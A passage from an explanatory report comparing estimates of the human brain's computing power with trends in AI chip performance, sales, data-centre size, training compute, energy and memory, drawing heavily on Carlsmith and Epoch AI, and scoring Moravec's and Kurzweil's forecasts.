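Individual neurons are noisy, and the brain often seems to use many of them to represent the same thing. One study that Carlsmith cites found that about ten variables could describe the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons. A program that worked with those variables might need far less computation than one that modelled every cell.

Applying the mechanistic method to a computer chip shows how large the overestimate could be. Nvidia's V100, an older AI chip, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 clock cycles a second. An investigator who didn't understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that it performs 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Its real speed is about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. A synapse may do more useful work than a transistor, but nobody knows whether synapses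 are the right unit to count.

The brain also evolved under constraints that engineers can avoid. It has to fit inside a skull, grow from a limited set of genes and run on little energy. Its parts are slow and unreliable, and evolution could only modify existing brains, not start again. Some of the brain's activity may exist only to cope with these limits.

Leaving out parts of the brain would save less computing power than one might expect. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, but most of them have few synapses, and it accounts for only about a tenth of the brain's mass. A few people born without a cerebellum have reportedly had nearly normal intelligence, though skills such as surgery or calligraphy may depend on it.

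Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower figure stronger overall, but nobody has confirmed the method on a whole animal. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, and a lack of computing power didn't seem to be the main obstacle. If simple models of neurons leave out something essential that nobody has yet identified, the range could be too low.

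### The energy limit

Physics offers a way to estimate a ceiling without knowing how neurons process information. A computer erases a bit when it resets it to 0 regardless of whether it was 0 or 1. Two possible states become one, so the computer's memory becomes more orderly. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total disorder to decrease, so the computer must make its surroundings more disordered by releasing heat. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy released per erased bit:

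E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At the brain's temperature of 310 K, E is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain that uses 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. In a 2016 paper, Sandberg used a lower minimum energy and got 1.6 × 10^22 bits a second.

To convert this into FLOP/s, Carlsmith considers an ideal computer with the brain's energy supply. An ordinary 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and keeps one, which erases at least eight bits. The computer could perform about 10^21 such operations a second. With current multiplier designs, which erase about 512 bits per 8-bit multiplication, it could perform only about 10^19 a second.

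The brain might exceed this limit if it computed without erasing information, because Landauer's principle applies only to erasure. For example, a computer that adds two numbers and keeps one of them along with the sum has erased nothing, because it can recover the other. In theory, computers can do any calculation reversibly in this way, with modest extra time and memory.

The brain is unlikely to rely on reversible computing, which needs parts that waste almost no energy, because a typical spike in the cortex releases at least ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the brain's useful operations fall well below the ceiling based on that minimum. Carlsmith agrees that the ceiling probably holds, but he doesn't consider it proved.

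At 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, the seven-layer network would erase at least 1.6 × 10^22 bits a second using ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, more than twice the brain's limit. Predicting a neuron's behavior might still require a network that large, but the neuron itself can't be performing all of the network's operations with that kind of arithmetic.

### Comparing communication

A well-designed computer balances calculation with communication, so that neither slows down the other. If the brain is similarly balanced, how fast it moves information is a clue to how much it computes. Carlsmith describes two attempts to estimate the brain's computing power this way, but did not check either in detail.

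Paul Christiano roughly estimated the brain's capacity for communication and found it no better than that of a V100 chip. This suggests the brain's computing power is at most equal to the chip's, about 10^14 FLOP/s. AI Impacts used a test that measures how quickly a supercomputer can follow links in a large random network. Counting each spike that reaches a synapse as one link, the group estimated that the brain follows between 2 × 10^13 and 6 × 10^14 links a second. Eight leading supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP per link, and applying that ratio to the brain gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

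The two answers differ by a factor of at least 100. The ratio in supercomputers reflects the price of chips and cables and the jobs engineers design the machines for. A brain has a physical connection for every synapse, so its ratio may be quite different. There's little reason to trust either result over the count of spikes.

### Carlsmith's conclusion

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that a computer with the right software could match the brain's abilities at 10^15 FLOP/s. He sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. These are personal judgements, and they leave a substantial chance that the requirement lies between the two figures. Carlsmith trained in philosophy, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been more sympathetic to low estimates than their field as a whole.

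Estimates of the computing power needed to copy a brain in detail are higher. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a brain would take from 10^15 FLOP/s, for a coarse model of groups of neurons, to 10^43 FLOP/s, for tracking individual molecules. In an informal poll, participants at a brain emulation workshop favoured a level of detail that would need between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s by Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates. These figures are compatible with Carlsmith's, because a program can match a person's abilities without reproducing how that person's brain works.

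### What the estimates can't settle

Carlsmith compares his approach to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by counting those in an existing bridge nearby. The count might show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not whether a better design would need only 20,000. Similarly, a sound estimate based on the brain shows how much computing power is sufficient, but the minimum might be much lower. Christiano thought the sufficient and minimum amounts might be close for some tasks, if the brain is already near the greatest possible efficiency at them and uses most of its resources to do them.

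The phrase "equivalent to the human brain" has no single clear meaning. It could refer to the least computing power that can do the brain's tasks by any method, but nobody knows how to work out that minimum from the single example of the brain. It could also mean the power needed to do those tasks in the way the brain does them. That depends on how closely a system must imitate the brain, and estimates for emulation vary greatly with that choice. Some people may have in mind a system that researchers could realistically discover and train, which depends on the state of AI research as much as on the brain. Others want to rate the brain as if it were a chip, although it has no designer's list of basic operations to count.

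The answer also depends on the task. A person doing sums on paper processes about one digit a second, so the first electronic computers could do the arithmetic of thousands of clerks. Moravec imagined rewiring a brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, and estimated that it would outperform those computers a millionfold. The early computers seemed powerful because people are so bad at arithmetic, but machines of that kind were far too slow to match human vision.

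FLOP/s doesn't measure memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes in total. The standard version of Nvidia's H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing 100 terabytes would take about 1,250 of these chips, or roughly 160 if a synapse holds one bit instead of eight. A more compact program might not need to store every synapse or simulate every spike. But a program that followed the brain's structure closely could run out of memory even on hardware with far more FLOP/s than it needed. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synapses and had to regenerate the connections at every step.

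An ordinary computer also has to move data back and forth between memory and processor, whereas the brain stores much of what it knows in the same synapses that process its signals. Carlsmith assumes that memory and communication are adequate, so a machine that meets his figures might still be unable to do a brain's work.

With these qualifications, 10^15 FLOP/s is a reasonable central estimate, with a working range of 10^13 to 10^17. Measuring hardware in "brain-equivalents" means little without giving the estimate used for the brain. One H100 is about one brain-equivalent at 10^15 FLOP/s, a hundred at 10^13, and a hundredth of one at 10^17.

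| Source | Basis | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Retina, scaled by size | 10^14 |
| Drexler | Speech and translation programs | Probably 10^15 or less |
| Carlsmith | Spikes, neurons and learning | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Carlsmith | Neural networks that predict the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Carlsmith | Image classifier and visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Carlsmith | Energy limit, for 8-bit operations | At most about 10^21 |
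| Christiano | Communication, compared with a V100 | 10^14 or less |
| AI Impacts | Communication, compared with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Emulation, at the levels of detail the workshop favoured | 10^18 to 10^25 |

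## How fast computing hardware has improved

The computing power of the human brain is fixed but not well known. Computing hardware is easier to measure, but hardware progress includes several quantities that grow at very different rates. The speed of individual chips doubles from older to newer models in more than two years, while the computation used in AI developers' largest training runs doubles about every five months, mainly because developers keep buying more chips and running them for longer.

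Epoch AI publishes the most complete set of measurements. The table gives its latest estimates as multiples per year, so 1.49 means a rise of 49% a year. The figure for the world's stock comes from adding up Epoch's estimates of chip sales.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Range | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per chip, 16-bit | 1.36 | 2.3 years | Not given | 2016–2025 |
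| Performance per dollar | 1.49 | 1.7 years | 1.36–1.66 | 2023–2025 |
| Performance per watt | 1.4 | 2 years | Not given | Up to 2024 |
| Memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped | 4.1 | 6 months | 4.0–4.5 | Since 2022 |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5 | 9 months | Not given | Since 2024 |
| World's stock of AI computing power | 2.9 | 8 months | Not given | 2025 |
| Largest data centre | 3.3 | 7 months | 2.3–5.1 | 2024–2026 |
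| Training compute of leading language models | 5 | 5.2 months | 4–6 | Since 2020 |

Performance per chip, per dollar and per watt depends on the technology. The other quantities also rise when companies buy more hardware, so they are a poor guide to when a computer with a given amount of computing power will become cheap.

### Speed and energy per chip

The rate of 36% a year for a single chip leaves out part of the gain for AI. Since 2017 Nvidia's AI chips have had tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. In the specifications that Epoch AI collects, an H100 reaches 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s on its ordinary 16-bit circuits and 9.9 × 10^14 on its tensor cores. Peak 16-bit speed rose about 130-fold, or 68% a year, from the P100 of 2016, which had no tensor cores, to the B300 of 2025. Part of that rise came from adding tensor cores, a step that designers can't repeat.

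Chipmakers have also made chips bigger. A B300 joins two large pieces of silicon in one package and draws up to 1,400 watts, twice as much as an H100. Two small chips can often do the work of one large one, so speed per chip means little without price and power consumption.

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the leading chips' performance per watt had doubled every two years. Nvidia's newer chips seem to have fallen behind that pace. By their specifications, the H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations a second per watt, and the B300, released almost three years later, performs about 1.8 × 10^12. That is an improvement of roughly a quarter, whereas growth of 40% a year would have multiplied performance per watt by more than 2.5. The B300 improved more at lower precision, but the 40% rate is for 16-bit arithmetic.

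### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI calculates price-performance from what buyers actually bought. For each quarter, it adds up the peak performance of all the AI chips sold and divides by their total cost:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip i × number sold) ÷ Σ (price of chip i × number sold)

A chip that sells in large numbers counts for more in the average than one that has better performance per dollar but that few companies can get. In the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e had almost six times the performance per dollar of an H100, but it accounted for less than 3% of spending. The average over all chips was 2.3 times the H100's figure.

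"Performance" here means operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones gets the same score for both. Epoch fits an exponential curve to data from the twelve quarters from 2023 to 2025 and calculates its 90% range by refitting the curve to many random resamples of that data.

Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The average rate was similar over a longer period. Adjusted for inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, and it has about 200 times the performance. That is a 37-fold gain per dollar in just over nine years, or about 47% a year.

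Peak specifications don't account for memory, data movement, or how well the software and the model suit the chip. The prices cover only the chips, not servers, networks or buildings. For Google's and Amazon's chips, Epoch uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes the chips look cheaper than they would to an outside customer.

Measured performance per dollar also depends on the number format. In Epoch AI's price-performance data, the GB300 delivers about a third more performance per dollar than the earlier GB200. In Epoch's sales data, however, the two generations have the same 8-bit speed per chip. The GB300's advantage is in 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use more for running models than for training them. Rating the GB300 on 8-bit arithmetic would lower the average performance per dollar at the end of 2025 by nearly a fifth.

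### Memory

To generate each token, the chips running a language model must read the model's weights from memory. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read or write per second. To keep their arithmetic circuits supplied with data, AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor.

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes a second, and that this total has grown 4.1-fold a year. That rate overstates the growth because the count starts from zero in 2022. The total works out to 3.5 terabytes a second for each of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, close to the 3.35 of an actual H100. Memory bandwidth has therefore grown about as fast as arithmetic capacity, although Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports faster growth on a newer measure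 of capacity for running AI agents.

### Chips sold and chips in use

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the numbers from revenue, prices and analysts' reports. It then converts them to H100-equivalents using each chip's peak 8-bit speed. Most estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Estimates for Nvidia are the most reliable and those for Amazon the least.

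Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, and in October that new capacity was doubling every nine. It fitted both figures to quarterly sales, although the wording suggests that the first describes all the chips in the world. The estimates differ mainly in their starting dates. The January estimate, 3.3-fold growth a year, began in 2022 and so included the boom after ChatGPT's release, when sales rose almost sixfold, from about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 535,000 a year later. The October estimate, 2.5-fold growth a year, began in 2024, after the boom.

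Over three years, quarterly sales would grow 36-fold at the January rate and 16-fold at the October rate. The October rate is the better guide to the near future because a single surge doesn't dominate it. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch couldn't distinguish this from chance or from a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Google's chips showed no such lull, as the computing power shipped by its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

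By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips worth 20.2 million H100-equivalents, up from about 7 million a year earlier. A 2.5-fold increase in 2026 would bring the total to about 50 million. These totals count all chips sold, including some that still lack a building or a power connection. They also include old chips that owners may have retired, but these make up only a small share because the stock is growing so quickly.

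The stock of AI computing power has so far grown slightly faster than one prominent forecast predicted. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, modelled the supply chain and projected that the stock would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. At that rate, it would have reached about 18 million at the end of 2025.

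### The largest data centre and the largest training runs

Epoch AI estimates the size of individual data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. The largest had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 (Colossus 1) and 760,000 in May 2026 (Meta's Prometheus). Epoch's estimate that the record size grows 3.3-fold a year is based on only ten record-setting observations. When Epoch varied the sizes and dates at random within their likely errors, it got rates from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

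In June 2026 Epoch projected 1.1 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2, and by November its estimate was 1.5 million. Epoch expected no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. The computing power of the largest site would then have grown about 2.2-fold a year since November 2026, well below the recent trend.

Training compute has grown faster than any of the hardware totals since 2024. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of the five largest language models at any given time has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. Developers used more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Epoch estimates that the length of training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year and accounts for about a third of the total increase in training compute since 2018. Training compute can grow faster than chip sales for a while because a developer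 can use a larger share of its chips for one run, but only until that run uses all of them.

### Better chips or more money?

Epoch's quarterly sales data let researchers separate improvements in chips from growth in spending, because the total performance bought equals the money spent multiplied by performance per dollar.

| Quarter | Spending on AI chips, in 2025 dollars | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) | Performance bought (first quarter of 2023 = 1) |
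|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | $3.8 billion | 0.92 | 1 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $22.4 billion | 0.94 | 6 |
| Last quarter of 2025 | $60.1 billion | 2.3 | 40 |

From the first row to the last, spending rose 16-fold and performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. Because these factors multiply, they are easiest to compare as doublings. Spending doubled four times and performance per dollar about 1.3 times, so spending accounts for three quarters of the growth.

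Better chips supplied almost none of the growth in computing power during 2023, but nearly half of it from early 2024 to the end of 2025. In 2023, spending rose sixfold while average performance per dollar barely improved. Over the later period, spending doubled 1.4 times and performance per dollar doubled 1.3 times.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used a different method, based on data from more than 500 machines, and also found an even split. The performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold. The faster chips also cost more, so performance per dollar grew more slowly than performance per chip.

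### The longer record

Moravec's 1998 graph of the calculating speed that $1,000 could buy goes back to mechanical calculators. Speed per dollar rose about a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, doubling every two years. Moravec thought the doubling time had shortened to 18 months in the 1980s and to a year by the late 1990s. If that acceleration had continued, price-performance would now be growing much faster than it is. Today's doubling time of 1.7 years is for different machines and a different measure of speed, but it is closer to the two years of 1940 to 1980 than to the one year of the late 1990s.

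Epoch AI found that the compute used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more. Forecasters who extrapolated from the price of computation, as Moravec did, could not have predicted this increase in spending from their graphs.

### Can spending keep rising?

If price-performance improves by 49% a year, companies must spend 68% more each year to keep the combined computing power of new chips growing 2.5-fold annually. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Three more years of 68% growth would take it to about $4.7 trillion, or roughly 4% of what the world economy now produces. Investors might pay that if AI earned enough, but spending can't keep growing this fast for another decade.

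If spending on chips levelled off, each year's purchases would still contain 49% more computing power than the last, as long as price-performance kept improving. But the amount bought each year would take 1.7 years to double instead of nine months. Chip prices might also fall if demand weakened, because Nvidia's profit margins are high.

Larger computing projects take longer to complete. A laboratory can rent up to about $30 million worth of GPUs almost at once, but a $3 billion data centre takes one or two years to build. A project costing around $300 billion would require chipmakers to build new factories, which takes four or five years. From these figures, Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning and use. Trends at the time pointed to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but these delays would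 push it back to about 2035.

Builders have beaten some of these expectations. xAI finished the first Colossus in 122 days. In 2025 Epoch expected Meta's Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030. By November 2026 it expected the site to have more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2 by January 2028. Even so, a gigawatt-scale data centre typically takes about two years to build. A company that decides to expand today won't have the new capacity before late 2028 unless it can take over a project already under way.

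### Electricity, memory and factories

The chips that companies had bought by January 2026 would draw more than 10 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Data centres use roughly twice as much power as their chips alone, so the total would be at least 20 gigawatts. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improved by 40% a year, electricity use would grow about 1.8-fold a year. After five years it would reach roughly 360 gigawatts, about three quarters of the average electricity use of the United States. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build, so electricity supply is likely to slow growth well before then, and even sooner if efficiency continues to lag.

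Memory is already scarce. AI chips used more than 90% of the world's output of high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and the price of that memory jumped in early 2026. AI chipmakers can no longer get much more of it by outbidding other buyers. To increase supply, memory companies have to build new production lines or convert lines that make ordinary memory for phones and computers.

The shortage also affects price-performance. Somala (2026) estimated in *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* that memory rose from 52% of component spending in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. At that share, a 50% rise in memory prices would raise the cost of a chip's components by almost a third. Epoch's price-performance series ends in 2025, so the rate of 49% a year does not include the 2026 price jump. A high-margin seller such as Nvidia could absorb some of the extra cost, but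 price-performance may well fall below the trend over the next few quarters.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that memory and packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit, limited chip output in 2025 more than processor factories did. Those factories could become a tighter constraint if demand keeps rising. Upgrading an existing factory takes about two years, and the machines alone take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Building a new leading-edge factory takes more than twice as long as an upgrade.

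### The end of simple shrinking

Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so engineers could fit more of them on a chip and run them faster without making the chip hotter. Voltages then stopped falling in proportion to transistor size, and clock speeds have risen little since. Chips have kept improving because they have more transistors, larger packages and circuits designed for AI.

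Some of these newer methods have obvious limits. Designers sped up arithmetic by shortening numbers from 32 bits to 16, then 8 and 4, but only two more halvings remain before a number has a single bit. Larger packages need more power and cooling. But price-performance grew by about 47% a year between 2016 and 2025, long after the easy gains from shrinking transistors had ended. A gradual slowdown seems more likely than a sudden stop, though nobody can predict with much confidence when it will begin.

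### The limit on training runs

Growth in training compute will probably slow before growth in price-performance does. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that developers will reach this length around 2027 (range 2025 to 2029). Developers could compensate by adding chips faster or by spreading one run across several data centres.

In spring 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still below that limit. It was for xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Colossus 2 would perform about 10^28 FLOP, twenty times as much, if it worked on a single model for nine months at 30% of its peak 16-bit speed. At fivefold growth a year, the trend would reach that size around mid-2027, less than two years after Grok 4. To stay on the trend after that, a developer would need a larger site or several sites working together.

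*Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that progress like that of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years. Epoch puts current growth at fivefold a year, which would fall to 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year under this forecast. Better price-performance could sustain about that rate if developers' budgets stopped growing.

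## When hardware passed the brain

Computers either passed the brain years ago or are still decades from doing so, depending on the estimate of the brain's computing power and the hardware budget. A single AI chip exceeded 10^13 FLOP/s by 2016 and reached 10^15 in 2022, and the largest data centre passed 10^21 in 2026. But $1,000, the price at which Moravec thought human-like machines would make economic sense, still buys well under 10^15 FLOP/s.

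### Working out the dates

Suppose a budget buys P FLOP/s today, the brain figure is B, and price-performance doubles every T years. The budget will buy one brain's worth of computing power after

t = T × log2(B / P) years,

where log2(B / P) is the number of doublings between P and B.

Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at about $25,000. By the end of 2025, the average AI chip offered 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, so $1,000 bought about 9 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Reaching 10^15 FLOP/s for $1,000 requires an 11-fold improvement, or 3.5 doublings, which would take about six years at the recent rate of one doubling every 1.7 years. At the end of 2025, $26,000, roughly the price of one H100, bought about 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

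| Brain figure (FLOP/s) | $1,000 of chips | $26,000 of chips | Largest data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | About 2019 | Before 2016 | Early 2000s |
| 10^15 | About 2032 | Late 2022 | Before 2022 |
| 10^17 | About 2043 | About 2035 | Before 2022 |
| 10^21 | About 2066 | About 2058 | Mid-2026 |

The 2019 date is interpolated from the prices of two Nvidia chips. The P100 cost $5,700 in 2016, or about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s per $1,000. By early 2022 the A100, at $12,000, provided about 2.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s per $1,000. If the price of computing fell steadily in between, $1,000 first bought 10^13 FLOP/s around 2019.

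Among large machines, several supercomputers exceeded 10^13 operations a second by the early 2000s, according to Moravec. Reaching 10^17 takes only about 300 A100s, and Nvidia sold more than 140,000 of them in early 2022, so the largest data centres must have passed 10^17 by then. Reaching 10^21 takes about a million H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to pass in July 2026. Epoch AI estimates that both Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene were above a million by November.

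The later dates in the table are much less certain. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a longer-run doubling time of about 2.5 years, which would delay 10^15 for $1,000 until about 2035 and 10^17 until about 2051. Also, $1,000 covers only a twenty-fifth of the price of an H100, and nobody can buy a fraction of a chip. If the rest of the machine cost as much as its chips, each future date would be one doubling time later.

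Some buyers get more computing power per dollar than average. In late 2024 Google paid about $4,100 for each TPU v6e, which is nearly as fast as an H100. At that price, $1,000 buys 2.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and at the recent rate of improvement Google would get 10^15 FLOP/s for $1,000 by about 2028. Outside customers couldn't buy the chip at that price.

### What a hundredfold error does to the date

If the brain's true computing power is 100 times higher than the forecaster assumed, hardware passes the brain about 6.6 doubling times later than forecast (2^6.6 ≈ 100). That delay is 11 years if price-performance doubles every 1.7 years and 17 years if it doubles every 2.5. The largest data centre has doubled in size every seven months, and at that rate the delay is less than four years.

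An error of 11 years was tolerable for a forecaster in 1975, but it matters a great deal to someone asking in 2026 whether cheap brain-level hardware has arrived. The working range for the brain's computing power, 10^13 to 10^17, spans 13 doublings, which take about 23 years at the trend in prices. For a $1,000 machine, the present falls within those 23 years.

### The world's chips, counted as brains

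In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. It later counted 20 million sold by the end of 2025 and estimated that about 16 million of them were operating. The latest measurement, 2.6-fold growth in the year to mid-2026, is consistent with the projection of about 50 million sold by the end of 2026.

| Stock of AI chips | H100-equivalents | Brains at 10^13 | Brains at 10^15 | Brains at 10^17 |
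|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 estimate | 15 million | 1.5 billion | 15 million | 150,000 |
| Revised, end of 2025 | 20 million | 2 billion | 20 million | 200,000 |
| Projected, end of 2026 | 50 million | 5 billion | 50 million | 500,000 |

At 10^21, the projected stock for the end of 2026 would amount to 50 brains.

The table uses the H100's 16-bit speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists 1.98 × 10^15 for 8-bit numbers, so every count would double if a brain-like program could run at that precision, as Carlsmith guesses. But these are peak speeds, and the counts would fall to a third if the program achieved only a third of the peak.

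There are about 8.2 billion people, and their number grows by just under 1% a year, while the stock of AI computing power nearly tripled in 2025. Assuming 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, chipmakers still added fewer brain-equivalents in 2025 (about 13 million) than the population added people (about 70 million). If the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chipmakers will add about 30 million in 2026 and 75 million in 2027, when they would exceed population growth for the first time. They passed that point years ago if a brain is equivalent to only 10^13 FLOP/s, and are still far from it if the figure is 10^17.

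If the same trend continued, AI chips would together match the computing power of all human brains around 2027 at 10^13 FLOP/s per brain, 2032 at 10^15 and 2037 at 10^17. Only the earliest of these dates is a reasonable extrapolation. At 10^15, the match would take 8.2 billion H100-equivalents. Even if efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, the data centres would need roughly twice as much electricity in 2032 as the United States uses on average.

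### How Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates turned out

Moravec made several forecasts over thirty years, each with its own budget and its own estimate of the brain's computing power. Kurzweil's best-known forecasts come from his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which uses an estimate of 10^16 calculations a second for the brain.

| Forecast | Brain figure | Hardware | Predicted date | Actual or projected date |
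|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, late 1970s | 10^12 | Supercomputer | Late 1990s | By 1998 |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10^13 | $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 | About 2016 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 machine | 2020s | About 2026 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 machine | About 2020 | About 2037 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 per person | All computers, against all people | Early 2030s | About 2035 |

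Moravec's forecasts of when hardware would match the brain were good. His 1970s forecast came true by his original estimate of the brain's computing power, but he had assumed an effort on the scale of the weapons laboratories. He had also raised that estimate a hundredfold by the time the machines existed. His forecast for a $10,000 computer was too cautious, since buying a P100 left more than $4,000 for the rest of the machine.

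The 1998 forecast is harder to score. By peak speed, $1,000 worth of average AI chips reached 10^14 operations per second around the start of 2026. But AI chips reach their peak only when multiplying blocks of numbers, and Moravec was counting the instructions of a universal computer, which can run any program. He drew this distinction for Deep Blue, whose special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer at chess while its general-purpose power was only 1,000 MIPS. An H100's ordinary 16-bit circuits are about seven times slower than the tensor cores that do its block multiplication. Counting only the ordinary circuits moves the date to about 2031, which is just outside the 2020s but close to the "about 2030" that Moravec gave in 2004.

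Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy 10^16 FLOP/s in 2020, but $1,000 worth of data-centre chips provided somewhat more than 10^13 that year, several hundred times less. His forecast for all the world's computers looks better, though it relies on the same estimate of the brain's computing power. Buyers greatly increased their spending on chips, which raised the world's total computing power enormously but not the amount that $1,000 could buy. The projected date of 2035 counts only AI chips and assumes that their total computing power will grow 2.5-fold a year for nine more years, which electricity supply will probably prevent.

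Much of the difference between the two records comes from the estimates of the brain's computing power. Kurzweil's is 100 times Moravec's, which by itself accounts for the 11 years between 2026 and 2037. If Moravec had used Kurzweil's 10^16 in 1998 and kept the same date, that forecast would have failed too. Hardware data can show that $1,000 bought as much computing power as Moravec predicted, but not that this amount matches the brain's.

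Developers have spent billions of dollars on single data centres, far more than Moravec expected anyone to pay. He thought it unlikely that anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to develop one artificial human when millions of real ones were available, so he concluded that AI research would have to wait for cheap machines. Developers could justify the spending partly because many customers share the finished model, and partly because a chip costing well over $1,000 can still earn back its price. An H100 bought for $25,000 and used for four years costs $6,250 a year before electricity, which is less than most salaries in rich countries. On that reasoning, the $26,000 column of the table matters more than the $1,000 one.

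### Energy

An H100 draws 700 watts and performs about 10^15 operations a second, so each operation takes 0.7 trillionths of a joule. A 20-watt brain's energy per operation depends on how many it performs. If the brain performs 10^13 operations a second, the H100 is about three times as efficient. At 10^15 the brain is 35 times as efficient as the H100, and at 10^17 it is 3,500 times.

Comparing complete systems is fairer. Colossus 2 draws 1,246 megawatts, or about 845 watts per H100-equivalent, and Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50%, bringing the total to 1,000 to 1,300 watts. The brain also depends on a body, which uses about 100 watts including the brain. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, a person does the same arithmetic as an H100-equivalent with about a tenth of the power.

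The newer B300 is still 28 times less efficient than the brain if the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s. Epoch AI's figures for how long chip efficiency takes to double range from two to 2.7 years. At those rates, a single chip would match the brain's efficiency between about 2035 and 2038. If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, it would take 13 to 18 years longer.

### Speed

Computer hardware has far greater raw speed than the brain. A neuron can fire at most several hundred to a thousand times a second, whereas an AI chip goes through more than a billion clock cycles. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, and many in the brain are much slower. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second. A signal takes at least 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. Light could travel 300 kilometres through fibre in that time, so computers that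 far apart could exchange signals as quickly as the two ends of one brain.

The brain's slow parts all work at once, while a chip reuses a much smaller number of fast circuits, so the circuits' speed doesn't make a program on a chip think a million times faster than a person. The FLOP/s figures already include this speed advantage, so it should not be counted again.

### Memory and bandwidth

The brain has its clearest lead in memory. Moravec observed that computers have had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second throughout their history. By his estimates the brain also fits this ratio, with 10^14 bytes and 10^14 instructions a second. AI chips have much less memory for their speed. An H100 has 8 × 10^10 bytes for 10^15 operations a second, about 12,500 times less memory than Moravec's ratio implies.

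A tenth of an H100, worth $2,500, supplies the 10^14 operations a second that Moravec estimated for the brain. Holding his estimate of 10^14 bytes of memory would take 1,250 H100s, which would cost about $31 million. Slower memory is cheaper but couldn't keep the arithmetic circuits busy. Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's memory is much lower, at 10^13 bits, and would fit in 16 H100s.

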